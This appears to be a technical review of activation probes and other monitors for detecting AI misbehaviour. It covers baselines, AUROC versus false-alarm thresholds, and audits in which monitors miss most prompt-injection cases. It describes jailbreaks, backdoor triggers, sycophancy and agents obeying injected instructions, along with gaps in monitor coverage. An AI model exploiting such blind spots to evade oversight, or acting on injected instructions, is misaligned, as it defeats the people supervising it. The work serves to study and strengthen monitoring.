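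### When unfamiliarity is good enough

Unfamiliarity is a reasonable proxy for misbehaviour when most bad behaviour occurs on unusual inputs and few harmless inputs are unusual.

Flagging unfamiliar input is easiest to justify when a system has a narrow job. If a mathematics tutor should decline questions about cooking anyway, flagging them does little harm. Flagging also suits known attacks that need strange input. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting caught nearly all the "do anything now" jailbreaks, and a hidden trigger made of odd characters may stand out in the same way. In either case, it helps if an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

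Odd wording and harmful content may be separable by layer. On three models, Min, Pham and Sun found that jailbreak templates and gibberish suffixes caused the largest deviations in layers 0 to 5, while plain harmful requests did so in layers 12 to 23. A detector that ignored the early layers might therefore raise fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with odd wording, though this would need testing.

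A general-purpose assistant is a much harder case. Its users write code, role-play and switch languages, so a narrow trusted set would produce constant false alarms. Adding all that variety to the trusted set reduces false alarms but also widens the region that counts as normal, so more harmful requests will fall inside it.

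## How much do activations add to what the text already reveals?

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so anyone with the prompt and a copy of the model can reproduce them. Activations therefore seem unable to contain anything that the text doesn't. This would be a problem for an overseer who wants fewer false alarms on odd but harmless prompts, and who might use activations in the hope of seeing what the model is about to do, whatever the wording.

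In one sense they can't. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes O for everything a monitor could observe at a given moment, A = f(O) for an activation that a fixed model computes from it, and Y for the behaviour to be predicted. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows O. O determines A, so this reduction is zero. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can't add information about what the data describe. Gao adds that any rule h(A) for predicting misbehaviour from the activation is also a rule for predicting it from the text, namely h(f(O)). The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

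In practice, probes still beat text classifiers quite often, both because tests don't always meet the conditions behind the equality and because nobody has the best possible text classifier.

### What the equality assumes

The text classifier has to see everything the model has read. Suppose a hidden system prompt tells a model to lie, and the classifier sees only the user's question. The activations then carry information from the system prompt that the classifier lacks. A probe on those activations has a real advantage, but showing the classifier the system prompt might remove it.

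The probe and the text classifier also have to be compared at the same point in the text. Models usually generate words partly at random, so an answer contains information that wasn't in the prompt. A probe that reads activations at the end of the answer can use this information, which isn't available to a classifier that sees only the prompt.

The weights matter too. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes θ for the weights, T for the transcript so far and H for all the activations up to that point. Then

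I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ),

so a monitor that knew the weights would learn nothing from the activations that it couldn't compute from the transcript. A monitor that doesn't know them can learn more, because activations also carry information about the weights. For example, suppose an auditor sends the same prompt to 1,000 models, half of which have a backdoor. A text classifier can only guess which models those are, since every prompt is identical. The activations differ between models and might separate the two groups perfectly.

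This exception matters a great deal for misbehaviour. A reader can't tell from the words "Quartz ledger:" that they are a trigger, because that depends on how someone trained the model. "Knowing the weights" here means being able to work out everything that follows from them, which nobody can do for a large language model just from having the file.

### Information that a simple classifier can use

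Even when all the conditions hold, the equality applies only to classifiers with unlimited ability. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt mentions the year 2024 or comes from a software engineer, but not when both are true, and that the four combinations are equally common.

Suppose a text's label depends on whether exactly one of two features is true. Two of the four combinations are bad and two are good, which makes four bad-good pairs to rank. A linear text classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are true. Whatever non-zero weights it uses, it ranks exactly two of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5. If one of the model's layers has already computed "exactly one of these is true", a linear probe on that layer scores 1.0. The model has added no information to the text, but it has done a calculation that the text classifier can't do,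 and a linear probe can read the result.

Denamganaï notes that the data-processing inequality can fail in this way for any reader with limited computing power. So the useful question is how much a probe improves on a particular text classifier, not whether activations contain more than the text. The improvement depends on how good that classifier is.

### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because a flexible probe may learn a task from its training examples instead of extracting something the model has computed.

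In a control task, the researcher assigns each word a random label and trains the same probe to predict it. The model can't have represented these arbitrary labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, which makes it better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy on the real task.

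In a related check, Jalal-Kamali (*From Behavior to Mechanism*, 2026) shuffled the labels of whole prompts and retrained a probe, 200 times per layer. From layer 16 onwards, the probe trained on the real labels beat every probe trained on shuffled ones. This rules out a lucky fit but not a confound such as prompt length, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the confound.

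### Conditional probing and the black-to-white boost

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and other colleagues proposed in 2021, is closer to what an overseer needs. The researcher trains one classifier on a baseline input and another on the baseline plus the activations, then subtracts:

gain = score(baseline and activations) − score(baseline).

A detector's added information is how much better its score and the baseline's score together predict misbehaviour than the baseline's score alone. We measure it by using the detector's score in place of the activations.

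Comparing a detector's AUROC with the text classifier's can be misleading about how much the detector adds. In the Gaussian model from earlier, a text classifier that separates good prompts from bad ones by d = 2 has an AUROC of 0.921, while a detector with d = 1 scores only 0.760. But if the detector's signal is independent of the text classifier's, the best combination of the two has d = √5 and scores 0.943, which is 0.022 higher than the text classifier alone. Another detector might score 0.921 and add nothing, because it responds to exactly the same features as the text classifier.

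Avi Parrack and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2025, the black-to-white performance boost. It is how much better a monitor with access to the model's internals performs than a black-box monitor, which has no such access. The black-box monitor can be a capable language model, which is potentially a much harder baseline to beat than word counts.

### The share of headroom

A gain of 0.05 means something different if the baseline scored 0.50 than if it scored 0.94. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore divides the gain by the room available for it, which Garg calls the headroom:

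U = (probe − floor) / (attainable maximum − floor).

The floor is the best score possible from simple inputs. In tests on prompts, it is the text-only floor, the score of a classifier given only the text, without activations. The attainable maximum is the best score possible from the full input. It may be below 1 because some outcomes are unpredictable.

Suppose a probe scores 0.89 and the attainable maximum is 0.95. With a text-only floor of 0.80, U = (0.89 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80) = 0.60. The same score gives a U of 0.87 with a floor of 0.50, and 0.14 with a floor of 0.88.

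If the target is a number T, Garg measures predictions by R², the share of T's variance that they explain. The floor is then

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

where O now stands for the simple inputs only, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once they are known. Replacing O with the full input gives the attainable maximum.

Garg tested the measure on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. The target was the studies' total precision, which depends on how much their true effects vary. The model had to infer that variation from the results. When Garg changed the data so that noise within each study dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the attainable maximum also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model was still extracting about the same share of the information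 available in the data. Conditional probing alone would have wrongly suggested that the model was extracting a much smaller share, because its gain roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

Garg could calculate the attainable maximum because the process that generated the data was known. For real language models that process is usually unknown, so Garg sets the maximum to 1, which can understate a positive U but never overstate it.

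### Why U is unstable near the top

With a maximum of 1, the formula becomes

U = 1 − (1 − probe) / (1 − floor).

When the floor is high, the floor and the probe both fall only slightly short of 1, so a small error in either score changes the ratio of their shortfalls a lot. In each row of this table, the probe's shortfall is half the floor's.

| Floor | Probe | U | U if the true floor is 0.01 lower | U if the true floor is 0.01 higher |
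|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

A text classifier that gets 98% of 200 prompts right makes four mistakes. If the score is accuracy, each additional prompt that the probe gets right then raises U by 0.25.

U is also unreliable when the maximum attainable score is unknown. In the table's last row, if mislabelled examples limit that maximum to 0.99, U is 0.75 instead of 0.50. When there is little headroom, Garg compares the raw scores directly.

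### When word counts nearly match the probe

Garg computed text-only baselines for four well-known sets of language-model probes, mostly by counting short sequences of letters or words. Scores are R² in the place rows and accuracy in the others.

| What the probe predicts | Text-only floor | Published probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | too little headroom |
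| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.16 and 0.04 |
| Othello board, as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of a statement, on a new kind of statement | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Every probe for a user's attributes scored within the margin of error of its text-only baseline. The conversations came from a model playing users with those attributes, and they contained plenty of clues. When Garg trained the word-sequence classifier on conversations from another model, GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of the baseline's high accuracy came from wording specific to the dataset. Garg concludes that these probes can't show whether the model represents its users' attributes.

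A probe that fails to beat a simple baseline may be testing for the information in the wrong form. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's baseline used a record of who had placed each disc and ignored the flips, yet it did better than a linear probe for black and white. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was almost perfect, which suggests that the model does keep track of the board.

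The same problem of high floors affects a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states an opinion, the model disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The model then either gives in or doesn't. A probe read the activations at the end of the model's reply. For comparison, a text classifier used the words in the reply, weighted by how distinctive they were.

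On Gemma 3 12B, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.97 for factual claims and 0.91 for opinions, compared with 0.98 and 0.93 for the probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the text classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, and the probe scored 0.91 and 0.92. The probe's AUROC was thus higher by 0.01 to 0.08. The smallest gap gives U = 0.33, but with rounding alone, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.57. Each test split also had only about 100 examples, too few to establish a gap of 0.01.

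GPT-5 labelled the conversations by reading them, so a good enough text reader would match the labels perfectly by definition. Activations could at most offer a cheaper way to get the same answer. Training a probe on one kind of sycophancy and testing it on the other may be more informative. On Llama, a probe trained on factual claims scored only 0.61 on opinions. Baez and colleagues don't give the text classifier's score on that test, so it is unclear whether the probe generalised better than word counts.

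### When the probe keeps its lead

Garg's clearest result in favour of activations comes from probes that classify statements as true or false. The probes came from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that models represent true and false statements along a line in activation space. For statements comparing two numbers, a text classifier using only word sequences predicted the truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores there were weak evidence that activations add information. But when both methods were trained on those comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the text classifier's accuracy fell to 0.49, while the probes reached 0.97.

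This is good evidence that the probes weren't relying on wording. It doesn't show that the text lacked the answer, since anyone who knows Spanish could judge the translations by reading them. A text classifier trained only on sentences about numbers was almost bound to fail on sentences about vocabulary. The probe had the advantage of using activations from a model that had already processed the sentences.

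Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, similarly test text classifiers with deliberately misleading words. Their probes predict, before the model answers, whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right. One misleading request states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live database, but the request already contains the answer.

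On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Three text baselines, including a modern sentence-embedding model, were right 83.3% to 86.0% of the time. On 220 misleading requests, the probes were right 58.2% to 62.3% of the time and the baselines 35.9% to 38.6%.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's lead over the best text baseline grew from 8 percentage points on ordinary requests to 22 on misleading ones, but its share of the headroom fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The probe depended less on surface wording than the baselines did, but it still performed much worse on the misleading requests. Reporting only the wider lead would hide that decline.

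Again, the information was in the text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled each misleading request from the text, and Choo and colleagues kept only the requests that passed its checks. A stronger text baseline could therefore probably have closed much of the gap. Asking the monitored models to classify the requests didn't work as well. Given four examples in the prompt, they classified only 54% to 69% of the ordinary requests correctly, but the comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests.

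### A baseline from the model's own uncertainty

Like a text classifier, a model's next-word probabilities offer a simple alternative to a probe. They are available without inspecting the model's layers, and they result from its full computation.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied physics problems with irrelevant details. One asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct answer, 36 J, for every floor area they tried, but increasing the area from 10 to 80 m² reduced its probability for that answer by a factor of about 2.8. The researchers built 155 sets of four problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and used algebra software to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They then trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, which sets would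 make its confidence drop sharply.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine signals combined, including uncertainty and prompt length | 0.705 |
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 0.727 |
| Probe on activations | 0.760 |
| Nine signals and activations | 0.772 |

The probe beat the baseline using the prompt's words by 0.11, but beat the uncertainty score by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding activations to the nine combined signals raised the AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. The test included only 135 sets of problems, and both intervals are compatible with a useful gain or none.

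Even 0.067 somewhat overstates what activations add. The nine-signal model did worse than the uncertainty score alone, probably because it had too few examples to learn how to combine the signals. Activations and the nine signals together gained 0.045 over the best single alternative. The probe also used the best of 28 layers, and Mishra and colleagues didn't adjust the interval for that choice. They recommend comparing any such monitor with the simplest signal that could plausibly explain its accuracy. This seems to me the right default for the field, because the same probe looks impressive next to a word count and marginal next to an uncertainty score.

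### The same probe on a model that never misbehaved

Jalal-Kamali used another language model to set the floor. Given 100 requests whose framing was mildly at odds with common values, such as drafting an unkind message, Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive reply to the rest. A probe on its activations just before it replied predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.)

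Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of these replies. Its activations depend on the text of the requests but not on the larger model's decision. The probe still reached 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and the smaller model apparently represents that ambiguity.

The larger model's probe closes about half of the remaining gap to the maximum score of 1. However, a 70-billion-parameter model also extracts more information from text than a 1-billion-parameter model, and Jalal-Kamali accepts that this could explain part of the difference. A better control would be an unrelated model of similar size. If its activations predicted Llama's replies equally well, the probe would be detecting features of the request rather than Llama's decision.

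A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the activations reflect the decision. Removing one direction from the activations cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one half of the requests, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. This shows that the model uses the direction, but not how much better a monitor would do with it than with the text.

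### Predicting a refusal and predicting a mistake

How much activations add also depends on what the monitor predicts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked small models 784 factual questions and sorted their replies into correct answers, refusals and confabulations (confident wrong answers). Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, which used the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned, its subject area, and its expected difficulty.

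On Qwen3 1.7B, activations barely helped to predict whether an answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the best baseline on all the questions, but 2.5 points below it on obscure ones. The probe's result is the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best of four methods, so Kazei warns against drawing conclusions from margins this small. Activations helped more in distinguishing refusals from confabulations. The margin was 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, though only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B.

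Kazei's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its last layers must encode that outcome before the first word appears. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so the model may not represent it. If this explanation is right, activations should be most useful for predicting what a model is about to do, and less useful for judging whether the result will be correct or harmful.

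However, the gain from using activations varies between models. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, activations improved predictions of correctness by 24.9 points on Llama but only 4.4 on Qwen. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, since a Qwen model slightly larger than the Llama one gained just 5.8 points. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from the models' later training. Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. A gain measured on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

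### Adding activations to a stronger text monitor

Gao directly measured how much activations add to text by training monitors on text, on activations and on both. On every task except the first in the table, the text monitors were stronger than word counts because they included forecasts from Qwen 14B, a language model that read the same text and predicted what would happen. The last column shows the gain from adding activations, divided by the gap between the text monitor's score and 1.

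| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.022 | 0.14 |

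The gains are all positive but small. On the last task, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.010 to 0.057, which includes zero. In Gao's earlier comparison on the injection task's training data, adding activations lowered the AUROC by 0.014. Gao considers an improvement over the text monitor established only for the first two tasks.

On the refusal task, adding the text monitor to the activation probe did not improve the result. One would expect this if the activations already summarised the relevant text. On the two agent tasks, the combined monitor did slightly worse than activations alone. An extra input can reduce performance when training data is limited.

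The best practical argument for probes is probably that they need little computation, which Gao's comparison leaves out. Running a second language model with 14 billion parameters takes far more computation than reading activations that the monitored model has already produced. In Gao's measurements, capturing one layer's activations added at most 0.067% to the running time. A probe that only matches a strong text monitor could still be worth using as a first filter, although it would provide no evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text.

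### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to describe activations in words. These descriptions seem to give an overseer more information than a score. Denamganaï tested whether a monitor that reads them can tell a true account from a false one.

For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of the conversation. It then wrote false rivals by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A monitor ranked the true account against eight rivals, using only the evidence it was given. Its score was the share of rivals that the true account beat. Denamganaï also gave the monitor shuffled evidence to see how far the accounts gave themselves away, and computed

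gain = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score).

This is U with shuffled evidence as the floor. When a language model acted as the monitor, it achieved these gains.

| What the monitor read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 92% to 100% |
| The autoencoder's description, Gemma 3 12B | about 25% |
| The autoencoder's description, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% |
| The answer of an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 19% |
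| The logit lens, a list of the words an activation most favours | at most 7% |

If the shuffled score is 0.60, a 12% gain means a score of only about 0.65. The descriptions mostly failed to convey details, but they did convey the general subject. On Qwen, monitors that had to identify which conversation a description came from gained 58% to 74%.

Denamganaï attributes this to developers training and evaluating the autoencoders on how accurately they rebuild the activation from its description. If the describing model always wrote "copyright" for "trademark" and vice versa, and the rebuilding model always swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but the description would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï found signs of such private conventions in one of the two autoencoders, though the conventions didn't explain its failure. Other researchers had already found that reconstruction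 can be nearly as accurate when the descriptions are less plausible. They started one autoencoder from implausible descriptions, and it explained 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for the standard version, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%.

The transcript settled which account was true in this test, so by the data-processing argument, no description of an activation could have beaten it. Denamganaï therefore also tested something the transcript doesn't settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether the model would have chosen differently without it. Running the model again without the hint provided the correct label. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read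 them recovered little of it.

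## Does a high ranking score make a usable alarm?

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but an overseer needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Nearly every case in deployment will be normal, so the threshold has to be high enough to flag only a few normal cases. AUROC is a poor guide to how many bad cases will still exceed that threshold.

AUROC averages the share of bad cases caught over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. If an overseer can flag at most 1% of normal cases, only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates from 0 to 1% matters, and that part contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

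Suppose monitor A scores every bad case below the top 5% of normal cases and above the rest. Its AUROC is 0.95. Monitor B scores 80% of bad cases above every normal one and ranks the other 20% at random, so its AUROC is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. A has the higher AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches no bad cases, while B catches about 80% of them.

### One real alarm in 106

Even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad cases while flagging 1% of normal ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is about 0.998. In a million cases, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

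Catching all 100 bad cases would raise the share of alarms that are real to only one in 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the paper's example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms if too many were false.

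Most alarms can still be false when failures are more common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that uses activations to find failed runs by AI agents. At a 10% false-positive rate, 25% of its alarms are right if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are right if 1% of runs fail.

Commercial systems work with much tighter limits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a jailbreak defence at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of production traffic. An earlier version refused 0.38%, and they say this rate and the amount of computing that version needed limited its use.

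One way to meet such a limit is for a monitor that uses little compute to pass suspicious cases to a better one. In the example above, suppose a second monitor checks the 10,094 alarms, again flagging 1% of normal cases but catching 90% of bad ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. The first monitor can then raise many more false alarms than would be acceptable from the whole system.

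Cunningham and colleagues use a probe on activations as the first stage. OpenAI's internal monitoring also starts with activation probes, after which a model reviews cases and an agent investigates them, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose thresholds for Google's Gemini models by minimising a weighted sum of errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

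### Tied on AUROC, far apart in use

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. In the table, normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The bad cases' scores also follow a bell curve, with its centre chosen to give an AUROC of 0.92.

| Standard deviation of bad cases' scores | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
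|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7% | 44% |
| 1 | 13% | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% | 77% |

In the first row, the bad cases' scores cluster tightly above most normal scores but below the highest ones, so a strict threshold misses nearly all the bad cases.

Real detectors show this pattern. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 families of jailbreak to test detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.942 for a family of attacks that add a specially constructed suffix. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

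Averaged over the 12 families, MTK and a rival called GradSafe had nearly equal AUROCs on Llama 2, 0.935 and 0.937. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, MTK caught 12.5% of attacks and GradSafe caught 22.0%. On Llama 3, MTK had a higher AUROC than a simple linear probe, 0.962 against 0.938, but at the 1% setting it caught 17.4% of attacks while the probe caught 41.6%.

One baseline measures only how improbable a prompt's wording is. Its AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.574, close to guessing, yet at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 17.1% of attacks, more than MTK did. It caught every attack with the strange suffix but did poorly on fluent ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught 57.0% of attacks and the baseline caught 25.2%. A fair comparison with a baseline therefore has to include results at the false-positive rate at which someone would use the detector.

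Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a smaller reversal. On single requests about cyberattacks, their activation monitor had a higher AUROC (0.962) than three language models that read the text (0.948 to 0.957). When they counted only false-positive rates below 10%, all three text monitors scored higher, although the smallest lead was within the margin of error. On long agent sessions, the activation monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The activation monitor was trained on over a million labelled passages, far more supervision than an anomaly detector gets.

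### What counts as one case

An agent may take many steps in one task, and a monitor may score each one. If a single alarm interrupts the task, the relevant false-alarm rate is the rate per task.

Suppose the monitor flags a normal step with probability p, and a harmless task has n steps. If the alarms are independent, the chance that none occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate per task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

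If a monitor falsely flags 5% of normal steps, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal 10-step task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. To keep the rate per task at 5%, the monitor could flag only about 0.5% of normal steps.

Steps in the same task share much of their text, so their alarms are probably correlated. The rate per task could range from 5%, if all ten steps always raised an alarm together, to 50%, if no two ever did. As Gao points out, the rate per task can't be calculated from the rate per step without knowing how the alarms depend on each other, so researchers need to measure false alarms on whole tasks.

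### Why 59 normal cases are the minimum

An overseer also needs enough normal cases to set the threshold. The strictest threshold that m normal cases can provide is the highest of their scores. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all normal cases would exceed it, which happens only if all m scores fall below the level that the top 5% exceed. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, it must be no more than 0.05, so

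m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4,

which means at least 59 cases. A 10% threshold needs 29 cases, a 1% threshold 299 and a 0.05% threshold 5,990.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) derive the general formula in *Neyman-Pearson classification* and give a medical example. A widely used lung cancer dataset includes only 31 patients with the rarer of two cancers, which is too few to certify by this method that a test misclassifies at most 5% of such patients.

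With more cases, the threshold can be lower than the highest score, but it still needs a safety margin. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 held-out cases exceeded the threshold. A threshold set this way has a true false-positive rate above 5% about half the time. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, no more than 38 of the 1,000 cases can exceed the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the normal cases are independent, that they come from the same population as those in deployment, and that the builder didn't use them to fit the detector. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request, for example, would not be independent. Even when the assumptions hold, the result gives an upper limit only on the overall false-alarm rate. Some groups of users may experience a much higher rate, and the monitor may catch no misbehaviour.

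### Gao's audit

Gao applied these calculations in an October 2026 audit of activation monitors. The audit used the four prediction tasks from the previous section, on which adding activations to the text monitors raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036.

| What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Normal cases for setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | One request | 69 |
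| Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse | One request | 372 |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction (AgentDojo) | One attack scenario, attempted ten times | 100 |
| Whether a browser agent's task will fail (ST-WebAgentBench) | One task template, with its variants | 23 |

Gao fitted the monitors on one set of cases, chose thresholds on a second set and tested them on a third. Each case in the second set contributed one score, the highest from any attempt in which the model behaved safely. Gao then chose the lowest threshold that gave 95% confidence of keeping the false-alarm rate within a limit of 5% or 10%. Gao fixed the thresholds before the test and kept failed runs in the records instead of replacing them.

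The next table gives the percentage of bad cases that each monitor caught, with the percentage of normal cases it actually flagged in brackets.

| | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, 5% setting | 37.7 (0.3) | 50.0 (1.0) | 64.2 (0.7) |
| High-stakes requests, 10% setting | 66.6 (5.0) | 64.6 (2.0) | 74.2 (2.3) |
| Refusals, 5% setting | 61.3 (4.7) | 71.9 (1.8) | 71.9 (2.4) |
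| Refusals, 10% setting | 74.1 (11.8) | 77.8 (8.7) | 78.2 (9.1) |
| AgentDojo, 5% setting | 5.3 (2.7) | 5.3 (0.0) | 2.6 (0.0) |
| AgentDojo, 10% setting | 57.9 (20.0) | 52.6 (18.7) | 57.9 (20.0) |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks. At the 5% setting, adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26.5 percentage points (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7), even though the AUROC had risen by only 0.018. Detection of refusals rose by 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% setting, detection rose by 7.6 points for high-stakes requests, with an interval that included zero, and by 4.1 points for refusals.

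The largest gain, on high-stakes requests, probably overstates how much activations add in general, because the text monitor there used only word features. With 69 normal cases, each monitor's 5% threshold was its highest score on any of them, so one odd request could have shifted the comparison. The intervals were computed with the thresholds held fixed, so they leave out this uncertainty.

The gain on refusals is better supported. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% setting was still 8.3 points on the other 762.

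Gao had required each monitor to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both the 5% and 10% false-positive settings, and none did. In an exploratory test on refusals, training a monitor for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals it caught at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

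### None of 38

In AgentDojo, the attacker's instruction reaches the agent through one of its tools, and the monitor reads the agent's activations just before its next step. The best AUROC, 0.92, came from a secondary version of the monitor that averaged activations over the agent's whole input. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, this version caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

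The contrast between 0.92 and zero is somewhat exaggerated, because the AUROC was computed on single attempts, while each of the 38 cases combines up to ten. Over whole cases, the main activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught two of the 38. Even catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The 10% thresholds flagged too many normal cases: 14 of 75 (18.7%) with activations alone, and 15 (20.0%) with text alone or with both. If the cases used to set the thresholds and the test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The text monitor did just as badly, so the likely cause is a difference between the two sets of tasks rather than a weakness of activations. At the 5% setting, all the correct alarms were in tasks using Slack, a workplace chat program, where the text monitor flagged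 14% of normal cases.

On the browser task, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but 23 normal cases are too few to certify that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below even 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold and didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

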